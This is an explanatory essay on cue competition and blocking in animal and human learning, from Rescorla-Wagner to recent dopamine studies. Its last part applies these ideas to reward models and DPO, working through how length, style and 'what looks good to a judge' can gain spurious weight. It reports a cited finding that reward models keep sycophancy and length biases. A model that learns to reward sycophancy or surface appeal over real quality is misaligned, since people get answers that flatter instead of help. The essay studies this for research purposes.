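The learning rate α_X now rises after a trial on which X predicted the outcome better than everything else present, and falls after a trial on which X did no better than the rest. In a blocking experiment, the added cue X starts with an ordinary learning rate, so the animal learns about it normally on the first compound trial. But cue A predicted the outcome far better on that trial, so α_X drops and the animal learns little more about X.

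The first compound trial therefore distinguishes this theory from the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which predicts almost no learning about X on that trial. *A Model for Pavlovian Learning* (Pearce and Hall, 1980) describes an experiment in which Mackintosh gave rats a single compound trial after they had learned to fear one of the cues. They learned as much about the added cue as rats with no earlier training, but learned nothing more about it from further compound trials. Kamin likewise found that all the measurable learning about his blocked light came from the first compound trial. The evidence conflicts, however, because Azorlosa and Cicala reported blocking after just one compound trial.

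A 1977 experiment by Mackintosh, Bygrave and Picton gives clearer support for changes in attention. Rats received four pairings of a light with shock, then one or two trials of a tone and the light together. On some of these trials, a surprising second shock came ten seconds after the first.

| Shocks on first compound trial | Shocks on second compound trial | Fear of the tone |
|---|---|---|
| One | No second trial | Weakest |
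| Two | No second trial | Equally weak |
| One | One or two | Intermediate |
| Two | One or two | Strongest |

The rats learned nothing more about the tone on the trial with the extra shock, but they learned more about it on the next trial. Kamin had suggested this possibility when an extra shock restored learning in his own rats, but he could not test it. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a larger outcome has its whole effect on the trial that contains it. In Mackintosh's theory, the surprise shows that the light is a worse predictor than it had seemed, so the tone keeps its learning rate for the next trial.

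The theory also explains why removing part of an outcome can restore learning. Dickinson, Hall and Mackintosh (1976) trained rats to expect two shocks eight seconds apart, then added a new cue and left out the second shock. The rats came to fear the new cue, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts they would learn that it signaled less shock.

### Attention to uncertain cues

In 1979 Hall and Pearce found a result that Mackintosh's rule cannot explain. They gave rats many pairings of a tone with a weak shock, then used the tone to signal a stronger one. These rats learned about the strong shock more slowly than rats that had received the weak shock after a light. The tone had been the best available predictor of the weak shock, so under Mackintosh's rule its learning rate should have risen.

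Pearce and Hall concluded that animals pay less attention to a cue once they know what follows it. They assumed that an animal can process only a few events at once and gains nothing by continuing to study a cue whose consequences it can predict. Their rule is

ΔV_X = S_X α_X λ, where α_X = |λ − ΣV| on the previous trial

S_X depends on the intensity of the cue. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the error counts, so an unexpectedly small outcome raises attention as much as an unexpectedly large one. The outcome never becomes less effective. Suppose S_X is 0.3, λ is 1 and a new cue X starts with an α of 0.5. If A already predicts the whole outcome, X gains 0.15 on the first compound trial. The error on that trial is 0, so α_X is 0 on the second trial and X gains nothing more.

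Oddly, the rule predicts that a few tones without any shock will help a rat learn that the tone now signals a strong shock, because they make the tone's consequences uncertain again. Pearce and Hall confirmed this. After two such tones, rats learned about the strong shock as readily as rats that had been trained with the light.

The rule also explains latent inhibition, the slower learning about a familiar cue, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot explain. When nothing follows a new tone, the outcome and the prediction are both 0, so α falls to 0. But the rule makes α fall after a single tone, while animals usually need to hear the tone many times before their learning about it slows. Like Mackintosh's theory and the Rescorla-Wagner rule, it also fails to explain why one cue can overshadow another after only one trial together. Pearce and Hall accepted that some further process must be involved.

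The two attention rules differ on whether accurate prediction raises or lowers attention, but both imply that an animal comes to attend less to a blocked cue. Le Pelley, Beesley and Suret (2007) found this in people. After they blocked learning about a cue and then paired it with a companion cue before a new outcome, participants learned less about the blocked cue than about its companion. Later theories, including Pearce and Mackintosh's (2010), combine both kinds of attention with a shared error.

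### The redundancy effect

A cue can be redundant in more than one way. If the outcome follows cue A alone and also follows A with X, then X is a blocked cue. A second redundant cue, Y, always appears with either B or C. The outcome follows B with Y but not C with Y, so B and C are enough to predict whether the outcome occurs, and Y adds nothing. In 2012, Pearce and colleagues reported that rats and pigeons responded more to the blocked cue X than to the uninformative cue Y, which psychologists call the redundancy effect.

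The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the opposite result. The observed result looks natural if one ignores the other cues, since the outcome always followed X and followed Y only half the time. But cue A can account for every outcome on its trials, so under the rule X should end at a strength of 0. Cue Y is like the light in the relative validity experiment when the tones were informative. With equal saliences and learning rates, B ends at two thirds, C at minus one third and Y at one third. Cue C becomes a signal that no outcome is coming, which protects Y from losing its strength on the trials without one.

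Uengoer, Lotz and Pearce found the same effect in people in 2013. Participants saw foods that a hypothetical patient had eaten and learned which meals caused stomach ache. They later rated the blocked food, X, as a more likely cause than the uninformative food, Y. The researchers suggested that people might attend more to blocked cues than to uninformative ones, because either A or X could predict the outcome on the compound trials, whereas B and C always predicted it better than Y did.

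Uengoer, Dwyer and colleagues (2019), in *A test for a difference in the associability of blocked and uninformative cues*, tested this idea. In the first of three experiments, 60 students learned which allergic reactions followed various foods, some blocked and some uninformative. They then saw each blocked food paired with each uninformative food and had to predict two new reactions. For one group the blocked food determined the reaction, and for the other the uninformative food did. If people pay more attention to blocked foods than to uninformative ones, the first group should have learned faster, but the groups did equally well. Any difference in attention might not have carried over to the new reactions, but later comparisons of the two kinds of cue found no difference either.

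Uengoer and colleagues therefore favour another part of Mackintosh's theory, the separate error for each cue. If the outcome always follows X, X's error pushes its strength towards 1, although falling attention may stop it well short of that. Y's error pushes its strength towards about 0.5, because half of Y's trials have no outcome. This fits the redundancy effect without requiring more attention to X. It also makes blocking depend entirely on attention, because if attention to X did not fall, a learner with separate errors would eventually give X as much strength as the cue it learned first.

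### Learned but not shown

A rat may learn that a blocked light precedes shock and still keep pressing the lever when the light comes on. Ralph Miller and Louis Matzel proposed a theory of this kind, the comparator hypothesis, in 1988. In this theory, a rat links a cue with any outcome that closely follows it, regardless of what other cues are present, and also links cues that occur together. Cues compete only when the rat responds, because it then compares what the light predicts directly with what the light predicts by reminding the rat of the noise.

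Suppose the light's direct link with shock has a strength of 0.9. The light also reminds the rat of the noise with a strength of 0.8, and the noise predicts shock with a strength of 0.9, so the indirect prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If fear depends on the difference between the direct link and the indirect prediction, fear of the light is only 0.18. If the noise then occurs repeatedly without shock until its link with shock falls to 0.1, the indirect prediction falls to 0.08 and fear of the light rises to 0.82, even though the rat has had no further experience of the light.

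Kamin had found no fear of the blocked light. *Blocking as a retrieval failure*, a 1982 paper from Miller's laboratory, tested whether reminders could bring that fear back. Thirsty rats learned that a tone preceded a shock to the feet, then received the tone and a light together before the shock. In a later test, rats that feared the light would interrupt their licking. Blocking weakened if the rats experienced the shock, the light or the apparatus again between training and the test.

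A reminder might make a rat more fearful in general, so the experimenters included rats whose compound trials had left out the light. The same reminders did not make these rats afraid of the light. In rats that had received the compound trials without earlier tone training, reminders did not increase fear of the light and tended to reduce it. *Blocking as a retrieval failure* concludes that blocking is at least partly due to a failure of retrieval, which does not rule out a failure of learning as well.

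In 1999 two laboratories published conflicting results with the more direct test. Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller found that fear of a blocked cue recovered after they extensively extinguished the blocking cue by presenting it repeatedly without the outcome. Peter Holland extinguished blocking and overshadowing cues in rats trained with food and found no recovery from either effect. He concluded that the rats had never learned about the weaker cue. The experiments used different outcomes and response measures, so the conflict does not show that either result was wrong. But a theory in which animals always learn about the blocked cue should predict recovery in both experiments.

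The dopamine experiments also fit a failure of learning better than a failure to express it. If Steinberg's rats had already been learning about the blocked cue normally, there would have been no missing learning for dopamine stimulation to restore. A defender of the comparator hypothesis could reply that stimulation made the new cue's direct link to reward unusually strong. The recovery experiments still show that a weak response does not prove that an animal has learned nothing.

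### Causal inference and backward blocking

An experimenter can reverse a blocking experiment by giving the compound trials first and the trials with A alone afterwards. If the learner then loses some of its belief in X, psychologists call the effect backward blocking. For example, someone who falls ill after eating prawns and mushrooms together might suspect both. If they fall ill again after eating prawns alone, they have less reason to suspect the mushrooms, even though the second meal contained none.

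The basic Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot make this revision, because it never changes the strength of an absent cue. If A and X each reach 0.5 in the compound trials, X stays at 0.5 no matter how often A later occurs alone.

A Bayesian learner tracks its uncertainty as well as its best estimates. One example is the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track changing quantities. Suppose the learner initially expects nothing from either cue, A or X, and is equally uncertain about both. Compound trials with an outcome of 1 show that the two strengths add up to 1, so its best estimate is 0.5 for each. It also learns that if A's true strength is above 0.5, X's must be below 0.5. When A alone then produces the whole outcome, the estimate for A rises to 1 and the estimate for X falls to 0.

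People revise their beliefs in this way. In a 1985 experiment by David Shanks, participants watched tanks cross a minefield in a computer game and judged how effective shells were at destroying them. They rated the shells as less effective if they also saw how often the mines destroyed tanks without any shells, even when they saw this afterwards. Edward Wasserman and Leyre Castro, among others, have linked such revisions to memory for which cues occurred together. If a learner has forgotten that the mushrooms and prawns were once on the same plate, a later meal of prawns can't lead it to give the mushrooms less credit.

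In 2004, David Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Alison Gopnik found backward blocking in four-year-olds. The children saw a machine that lit up and played music when certain blocks, called blickets, were on it. Two blocks together activated the machine, and then one of them activated it alone. The children were less likely to call the other block a blicket if they had previously learned that blickets were rare.

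Bayes' rule shows why the frequency of blickets should matter. Let q be the proportion of blocks that are blickets, and suppose any blicket always activates the machine.

| Probability that the second block is a blicket | Blickets rare (q = 0.2) | Blickets common (q = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any trial | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| After both blocks activate the machine together | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| After the first block activates it alone | 0.20 | 0.80 |

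The last trial removes the reason to think the second block has an effect, but it gives no evidence that the block has none. The child should therefore return to the original expectation about that block.

This kind of inference can also explain the redundancy effect. The blocked food X has never appeared without A, which causes stomach ache on its own, so a participant has no evidence about X and might still suspect it. But the uninformative food Y appeared with C and no stomach ache followed. If foods can cause stomach ache but not prevent it, Y must be safe. The explanation depends on that assumption. A Kalman filter that starts with no expectations and allows C to have negative strength gives Y a strength of one third and X a strength of 0, as the Rescorla-Wagner rule does.

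Assumptions about how causes combine can affect ordinary blocking too. If A and X each caused an allergic reaction, a person might expect a worse reaction to both together. If the reaction is no worse, that is evidence against X, but only if the reaction to A alone could have been worse. De Houwer, Beckers and Glautier reported in 2002 that blocking was weaker when the outcome was already at its maximum. In 2006 Beckers and colleagues found a similar effect in rats. Blocking was weaker if the rats had first learned, with other cues, that two signals together led to no more shock than one.

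But the rats may not have been reasoning. In 2010 Mark Haselgrove showed that an associative model could produce the same results if learning about the first cues generalised to the later ones. Backward blocking also has simpler explanations. In 1994 Linda Van Hamme and Edward Wasserman changed the Rescorla-Wagner rule to give an absent cue a negative learning rate when the animal has reason to expect it. If αβ for the absent X is −0.1 and the error is 0.5, X's associative strength falls by 0.05 on the first trial with A alone. The comparator hypothesis also predicts a weaker response to X, because extra pairings of A with the outcome strengthen the indirect prediction.

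Backward blocking is harder to obtain in animals than in people. Miller and Matute reported in 1996 that it did not appear in rats when the cues directly signalled an important outcome such as shock. It did appear when the cues were first paired with a neutral event and the rats only later learned that this event preceded shock. Miller and Matute suggested that animals are slow to stop responding to a cue once it signals danger. This would also explain why backward blocking appears in the human experiments, in which a tank explodes on a screen and nothing happens to the participant.

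In Kamin's main experiment, one group of rats had the noise trials last, which is a version of backward blocking. These rats feared the light less than rats given only compound trials, as expected if rats are Bayesian learners, but the difference could also be due to the delay, which was Kamin's explanation.

### Learning backwards from the outcome

The theories so far mostly describe animals as learning what follows a cue. Vijay Mohan Namboodiri and colleagues proposed in 2022 that animals instead learn what comes before an outcome. They call their model adjusted net contingency for causal relations, or ANCCR. When a reward arrives, the animal updates its memory of how often rewards follow each cue's appearance, in the sense of how many rewards had that cue before them. It then uses Bayes' rule to convert this memory into a prediction:

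P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

The probabilities in the two directions can differ greatly. If a bell precedes every meal but only one bell in ten is followed by a meal, P(bell | meal) is 1 while P(meal | bell) is 0.1. In ANCCR, dopamine signals whether the animal should learn an event's causes, instead of signalling a prediction error.

Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, tested the model by giving rats extra rewards. A tone and a white noise each lasted 20 seconds and led to a reward half the time, one to grain pellets and the other to sucrose water. The experimenters then gave one of these rewards freely between trials. The rats went to the food port less during the cue for that reward than during the other cue, and their dopamine neurons responded less to that cue.

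If the surroundings had simply acquired a general value, they should have competed equally with both cues. Garr and colleagues found no sign that the surroundings explained the difference. The dopamine response to the reward was also smaller after the degraded cue, whereas a simple prediction error should have been larger, since the rats seemed to expect that reward less. ANCCR reproduced most of the results because it tracks each pairing of cue and reward separately.

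Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, designed an experiment to separate the two directions of learning. Thirsty mice smelled odour A on 40% of trials, and water followed it 75% of the time. They smelled odour B on 20% of trials, and water never followed it. The other 40% of trials were blank. The experimenters then gave one group of mice water without warning on 75% of the blank trials. Another group received the same extra water, but it was preceded by a third odour, C.

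| Per 100 trials | Original training | Extra water without a cue | Extra water after odour C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water after odour A | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Extra water | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| P(water \| A) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ΔP for A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| P(A \| water) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

ΔP changes by the same amount in the two groups with extra water, and so does the backward probability. But mice given the extra water without warning licked less in response to odour A, while mice given it after odour C licked as much as before. The dopamine response to odour A also fell much more in the mice that had no warning. Rescorla and Durlach found something similar in the 1980s when they signalled extra shocks or food. Qian and colleagues simulated ANCCR with about 21,000 combinations of settings, and none reproduced the difference between the groups.

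Temporal-difference learning did reproduce it, provided the model represented the time between trials. In this method, the error when an odour arrives is

error = reward now + γ × value of the new situation − value of the old situation

where γ reduces the value of later rewards. Odour A always promises the same amount of water. But if water can arrive without warning, the mouse already expects some before the odour, so the odour improves its prospects less. If odour C must come first, the water is at least an odour away, and the value just before a trial rises less.

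The best-fitting model assumed that a mouse is unsure whether the next trial is about to begin. After odour B, which guaranteed at least ten seconds without water, mice in the uncued group stopped licking and gradually started again. That fits growing anticipation better than a constant expectation attached to the surroundings. A recurrent neural network trained only to predict the water developed similar internal states. Qian and colleagues also reproduced the results from the rats with two kinds of food. A commentary in the same journal, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), took the findings as support for prediction errors.

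### The 2026 replies

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, reply that the mice may have treated odours A and C as partly the same cue. Water after odour C would then partly count as water after A, which would protect the response to A. They note that Qian's mice learned about odour C quickly, as expected if learning about A carried over. This explanation is plausible, but it adds a process that was not in the original model. In Jeong and colleagues' own experiments, similar protection delayed the change in response but did not prevent it. Running Qian's experiment for more sessions could therefore test the explanation, because the response to A should eventually weaken if generalisation was only delaying the loss.

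The same paper reports new evidence for learning at the time of the outcome. Jeong and colleagues taught mice that two tones, A and B, each led to sucrose half the time. They then presented A without sucrose until the mice stopped licking in response to it. One group had only these trials, while a second group also had trials on which B still led to sucrose. After a period in which neither tone led to sucrose, they restored the original conditions.

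The first group responded to A again within a few trials, so the mice had kept the old memory. The second group took as long as it had taken to learn about A originally, and 40% of those mice never responded to it again. In ANCCR, withholding sucrose after A leaves the backward memory intact because the mouse updates it only when sucrose arrives. Giving sucrose after B weakens that memory because A did not precede the sucrose.

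Rescorla's objection to unpaired controls applies to this comparison. With sucrose available only after B, tone A had a negative contingency and might have become a signal for no sucrose, which would also slow relearning. A third group makes this explanation less likely. These mice first had five daily sessions with A alone and no sucrose, then separate sessions with B and sucrose. They too were slower to relearn about A than about B, although the sucrose came days after A was last presented. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot produce this effect.

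Dopamine at the time of the reward seems necessary for the loss. When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons as sucrose arrived after B, the mice later relearned about A quickly. The network that had matched Qian's results did not reproduce the difference between the first two groups. One older model, in which an animal infers hidden changes of context, reproduced it but did not predict the effect of suppressing dopamine.

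*Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the prediction-error side, raises the possibility that what Qian's mice had learned about odour A had not changed. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings and found that mice licked more on trials when odour A produced a larger burst of dopamine. On the last day of initial training, when learning should have been complete, the correlation between burst size and licking averaged 0.33 across 14 mice. Licking also tended to increase just after spontaneous bursts between trials, though not reliably in the group given cued extra water.

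If dopamine directly encourages licking, uncued water could make mice lick less by shrinking the dopamine burst at odour A, without changing their estimate of the water that will follow. The immediate return of licking when the experimenters removed the extra water fits this explanation. Hennig and colleagues acknowledge that variation in how clearly a mouse smells the odour could produce part of the correlation. In the experiment with two foods, rats continued to respond less to the degraded cue when the original conditions returned, which Garr and colleagues took as evidence of a lasting change in learning.

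*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. The total time needed for learning stayed about the same even when the number of cue-reward experiences varied twentyfold. This follows from backward learning, but a temporal-difference model could also account for it if its learning rate depended on the interval between rewards.

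On the other side, *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes work by Naoshige Uchida's team on the connection from the striatum to dopamine neurons. Stimulating one type of striatal neuron produced a burst of dopamine activity and then a delayed drop, which approximately subtracts the previous value from the current one. This happened even in untrained mice. Namboodiri told Mesa that the result does not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which involves a similar subtraction.

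### What happens to a redundant association

The theories differ in what they predict an animal will retain about a redundant cue, and later experience with the competing cue can test between them. The table compares these predictions for a learner that has received cues A and X together before an outcome and now receives A alone.

| Theory | X if the outcome follows A alone | X if nothing follows A alone |
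|---|---|---|
| Rescorla-Wagner | No change | No change |
| Mackintosh, Pearce-Hall | No change | No change |
| Comparator | Link intact, weaker response | Link intact, stronger response |
| Causal inference | Belief falls | Belief rises |
| ANCCR | Backward memory weakens | Backward memory intact |

If a learner never forms the redundant association, it cannot use that association when the main cue stops working. Kamin's rats had this difficulty when the noise alone became safe and only the added light signalled danger. If the association forms but stays hidden, it can reappear without new training, so a test that finds no response does not show that the association is absent. If the learner can revise the association later, an early mistake does less harm, but the learner has to remember which cues occurred together.

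The evidence favours different answers for different learners. Adults and four-year-olds revise their beliefs about absent cues, at least when the outcome is a picture on a screen or a toy that lights up. Rats trained with shock or food usually show little sign of backward blocking, and reports that they recover from ordinary blocking vary with the laboratory and the procedure. The best recent evidence that animals can also revise an association in a cue's absence comes from the mice that lost their memory of a tone when sucrose followed a different tone.

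## How training on comparisons resembles the Rescorla-Wagner rule, and where it differs

A reward model's learning rule has the same main component as the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a single error that updates every feature at once. Developers write the reward model's rule, so anyone can calculate how it treats a redundant feature, at least in a simple model. Psychologists have to infer an animal's learning rule from its behaviour, and they still disagree about it.

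### The update for one comparison

Suppose an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, Σ w_i f_i, where f_i is the value of feature i and w_i is its weight. Let d_i be the value of feature i in the preferred answer minus its value in the rejected one. The margin is then m = Σ w_i d_i, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the recorded choice a probability of σ(m). Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

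loss = −log σ(m)

The loss changes with the margin at a rate of −(1 − σ(m)), and the margin changes with w_i at a rate of d_i. A gradient step of size η therefore changes each weight by

Δw_i = η (1 − σ(m)) d_i

The factor 1 − σ(m) is the error, which is the probability the model gave to the choice the rater did not make. The error is 0.5 if the model scored both answers equally, about 0.05 if it scored the preferred answer 3 points higher, and about 0.95 if it scored the rejected answer 3 points higher.

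The likeness to the Rescorla-Wagner rule is easier to see if the two answers are A and B in a fixed order. Let x_i be the value of feature i in A minus its value in B, and let y be 1 if the rater prefers A and 0 otherwise. The two rules are then

comparisons: Δw_i = η x_i (y − σ(Σ w_j x_j))

Rescorla-Wagner: Δw_i = η x_i (λ − Σ w_j x_j)

Training on comparisons and the Rescorla-Wagner rule both change each input's weight in proportion to the size of the input times the prediction error, which is what happened minus what the learner predicted from all the inputs together. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) also writes the Rescorla-Wagner rule in this form, representing the cues on a trial as a vector.

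| | Rescorla-Wagner | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whether a cue is present | How much two answers differ in a feature |
| Prediction | Summed strengths | Summed weights, passed through σ |
| A weight stays the same when | The cue is absent | Both answers have the feature equally |
| The error on one trial is zero when | The prediction equals the outcome | Never |

### What comparisons can and cannot identify

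Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so its effect on their scores cancels, as does the effect of anything else they share. A comparison therefore has no constant background like the box in Rescorla's experiments. Each pair also contains its own control, because the rater sees another answer to the same prompt.

This protects well against coincidental features. Suppose 40% of answers contain a semicolon, regardless of their quality. In 48% of pairs, only one answer has a semicolon, and raters prefer that answer as often as they reject it, so the weight rises as often as it falls and stays near zero on average. If semicolons were the only feature, the weight would typically be about 0.2 away from zero by chance after 100 pairs in which only one answer has a semicolon, and about 0.02 away after 10,000.

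Cancellation also leaves parts of the reward function undetermined. If both answers in every pair open with a greeting, the data contain no information about greetings, and a linear model keeps its initial weight on them. A policy that later drops the greeting, or repeats it three times, will get a score that raters have never tested. Similarly, if raters never compare one group of answers with another, adding ten points to every score in one group does not change the fit. Pukdee and colleagues find that the number of comparisons a model needs depends partly on how well those comparisons connect the answers.

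The way developers assemble pairs can itself create a preference. Pukdee and colleagues consider data in which preferred answers come from one source and rejected answers from another, drawn independently for each prompt. The fitted score of an answer is then ln(p₊/p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the preferred and rejected sources produce it. If a phrase is three times as common in the preferred source and the sources are otherwise alike, the phrase adds ln 3, or about 1.1 points, to an answer's score, even if no rater cared about it.

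### Quality and length

To see how features compete, suppose one answer in every pair is better, and raters choose it 80% of the time whatever its length. The difference in quality is always 1. The difference in length is 1 if the better answer is longer and −1 if it is shorter.

If the better answer is longer in half of the pairs, the weights must satisfy two equations:

better answer longer: w_quality + w_length = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386

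better answer shorter: w_quality − w_length = 1.386

The only solution is a weight of 1.386 for quality and 0 for length. If the better answer is always longer, only the first equation remains, and it fixes only the sum of the weights. Weights of 0 for quality and 1.386 for length would then fit just as well. Training that starts with both weights at zero changes them equally, so each ends at 0.693. The model then predicts that a rater will prefer the longer of two equally good answers two thirds of the time, although the raters in this example don't care about length.

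The split also depends on scale. If length differences are twice as large, the weights must satisfy w_quality + 2w_length = 1.386, and each training step changes the length weight twice as much as the quality weight. Training from zero then gives weights of 0.277 for quality and 0.555 for length, so length supplies 2 × 0.555 = 1.109 of the margin, or 80%. Doubling the length difference doubles the length weight relative to the quality weight, and that weight then multiplies a difference twice as large. The effect on the split is the same as making a cue four times as salient in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. In a neural network, the scale depends on how strongly the network's internal state represents each feature, which developers do not set directly.

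In principle, a few exceptions are enough to restore the right weight for length. If the better answer is longer in 90% of pairs, both equations apply again and the best weight for length is 0. This result depends on the shared error, because the longer answer wins 74% of the time in those data and a learner with a separate error for each feature would give length a weight of about 1.05.

Reaching zero can take a long time, however. The next table follows the average update from zero with η = 0.01.

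| Pairs in which the better answer is longer | Highest weight on length | Weight on length after 5,000 pairs | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A reward model quickly learns to put weight on length because better answers are usually longer, and only pairs in which the better answer is shorter reduce that weight. If one pair in a hundred is like this, a model trained on 5,000 pairs still weights length much as it would if the better answer were always longer.

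### Whether this amounts to blocking

Blocking could protect reward models from spurious associations, as it does animals, but only under several conditions that experimenters arrange in a blocking experiment and developers may not. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a shared error produces blocking, and reward models also learn from a shared error. If quality predicts the labels and these conditions hold, length should get no credit once the model has learned about quality.

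Kamin's rats learned that the noise predicted a shock before he added the light. Developers normally shuffle their comparisons, so a reward model has no such earlier phase, and it cannot yet predict any of the outcome when it first sees quality and length together. Both features then gain weight at once, and each gains less than it would alone, which is called overshadowing.

Shuffling also helps by repeatedly returning the model to pairs that can correct earlier mistakes, as do multiple passes through unshuffled data. Suppose the model first trains on pairs in which the better answer is always longer, and the quality and length weights both reach 0.693. It then trains on pairs of equal length until the quality weight reaches 1.386. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, learning would end there with too much credit for the redundant cue. But if the model returns to the original pairs, their margin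 is now 2.079, and it predicts that the better answer will win 89% of the time instead of 80%. Both weights fall equally until the prediction returns to 80%, which leaves the length weight at 0.347. If training on each set continues until the weights settle, every further round halves the length weight.

The result is the same as in backward blocking, but a reward model does not have to store which features occurred together, because developers can train it on the old pairs again.

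A more basic difference is that the error on a comparison never reaches zero. This does little harm when raters sometimes disagree. At a margin of 1.386, an expected choice raises the weights in proportion to 0.2 and an unexpected one lowers them in proportion to 0.8. If raters make the expected choice 80% of the time, these changes cancel on average. If length then starts to accompany quality, its weight doesn't change on average, so blocking is complete.

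If raters always choose the better answer, learning never stops, however large the margin becomes. With η = 0.01, training on about 2,200 pairs that differ only in quality raises the weight on quality to 3. Another 2,200 pairs in which the better answer is also longer then raise the weight on length to 0.57, compared with 1.86 without the earlier pairs. Blocking is therefore only partial, and length keeps slowly gaining weight for as long as training continues. As a result, perfectly consistent raters protect less against a redundant feature than raters who sometimes disagree.

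Competition also protects whichever feature gains credit first, even if it is a shortcut. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, describe data that could protect a shortcut in this way. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the comparison loss to the policy, without a separate reward model. The preferred answer to each question was a reference answer, and the rejected one was the model's own attempt. About two thirds of the attempts agreed with the reference on the facts and differed only in style.

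In such data, style differs in every pair but accuracy differs in only one pair in three. If the differences are equally large, the weight for style initially grows three times as fast as the weight for accuracy. Style then corresponds to Kamin's noise, which sometimes came before the shock without the light, and accuracy corresponds to the added light. Standard DPO did not make the model's answers more accurate. Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute this to training the model against correct answers, so the result is consistent with a shortcut blocking the real cause but does not demonstrate it.

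Cue competition cannot remove rater bias. Suppose raters choose the better answer 87% of the time when it is longer and 71% of the time when it is shorter. The fitted weights are about 1.4 for quality and 0.5 for length, and both accurately describe the raters. Length changes the odds of winning at a given quality, so its contingency with the labels is real.

A commenter on the blog post *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* raises a harder case. In it, labels record what looks good to a judge who makes little effort, and looking good has a correlation of 0.8 with being good. Looking good is then the best predictor of the label, and real quality is redundant. A learner with ideal cue competition would remove the weight from real quality, which is the property the developers wanted.

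Measuring a bias in a finished reward model does not show which of these failures caused it. *One Bias After Another* reports that biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist in five high-quality reward models. Raters may have favoured those properties, or training may have given them credit that belonged to something else.

### Mean bias and leakage

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that, under their assumptions, preference training generally gives spurious features some weight even with unlimited data. This is a less hopeful conclusion than that of the length example. They analyze DPO with a fixed set of features, which includes a linear reward model as a special case. To obtain a formula, they replace σ(m) with the line ½ + m/4, which is accurate to within 0.02 for margins between −1 and 1.

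With one quality feature and one spurious feature, each scaled so that its squared difference averages 1, their solution for a reward model simplifies to

w_spurious = 2 (μ_s − ρ μ_c) / (1 − ρ²)

Here μ_c is the average amount by which the preferred answer exceeds the rejected one in quality, and μ_s is the same average for the spurious feature. The average product of the two differences, ρ, measures how closely the features go together within pairs. Under this formula, the spurious feature can gain weight in two ways.

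*Mean bias* means that μ_s is not zero, so preferred answers have, on average, either more or less of the spurious feature than rejected ones. An untrained model has an error of one half on every pair, so the spurious weight moves by ημ_s/2 on average in the first step. The model starts to reward or penalize the feature before it has learned anything about quality.

*Leakage* means that ρ is not zero, so the spurious feature varies with quality. Some of the credit for quality then affects the spurious weight, even if preferred and rejected answers have the same amount of the feature on average. Because of the minus sign in the formula, leakage gives a negative weight to a feature that increases with quality, while mean bias in the feature's favour gives it a positive weight.

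Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove either effect, because μ_s, μ_c and ρ do not depend on the number of pairs. Moya and colleagues divide the loss of performance in a new setting into two parts. The first comes from having too few examples and shrinks as the dataset grows. The second comes from a change in the correlations and remains even with more data. To a first approximation, the second part is proportional to the spurious weight times the change in μ_s, so a spurious weight does little harm while the old correlation holds. Optimising a policy can itself break that correlation, because the policy can make answers longer without making them better.

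### Why the length example gives a weight of zero

Both routes are present in the length example. When the better answer is longer in 90% of pairs, μ_c is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and ρ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The preferred answer is longer in 74% of pairs, so μ_s is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, which equals ρμ_c. Mean bias adds 2.67 to the length weight and leakage subtracts 2.67, so they cancel.

This is consistent with the theorem, under which spurious weights are only "generically" nonzero. Moya and colleagues define the exceptions as a set of cases with measure zero, so averages and correlations chosen at random would almost never cancel exactly. They also point out that their theory does not require raters to follow the Bradley-Terry model. But if raters do follow it and respond only to quality, the averages can't take arbitrary values. Preferred answers are then longer only to the extent that better answers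 are longer, and the averages and correlations always cancel.

For small margins, the same algebra works with any number of features. Pukdee and colleagues' result also covers larger margins. If a Bradley-Terry model with no weight on length describes the raters, the best fit reproduces their preferences. If the pairs also separate length from quality, the fit can do this only by giving length zero weight. The theorem and the example are therefore compatible, but they make different assumptions about raters.

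Leakage without mean bias can be a sign of rater bias. Suppose the better answer is longer in 60% of pairs, and raters choose it 75% of the time when it is longer but 87.5% when it is shorter. Preferred and rejected answers then have the same average length, so μ_s is 0, while ρ is 0.2. The exact fit gives length a weight of −0.42, which correctly describes the raters, since they preferred shorter answers when quality was equal.

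The small-margin approximation creates another difference because it is most reliable for pairs on which raters often disagree. The blog post states that training will put weight on what merely looks good even if the labels perfectly match what is good. But training on perfect labels keeps increasing the margins, so the approximation can describe only the early part of that training.

### Where spurious weight survives unbiased raters

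Moya and colleagues still found lasting spurious weight in experiments where the labels depended only on quality. The reasons differ between experiments, and most have a counterpart in the length example.

The demonstration with a reward model uses five items, and the spurious feature is present in exactly the items that have one particular causal feature. The comparisons therefore determine only the sum of the two features' weights, as also happens when the better answer is always longer. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the data separate all the features.

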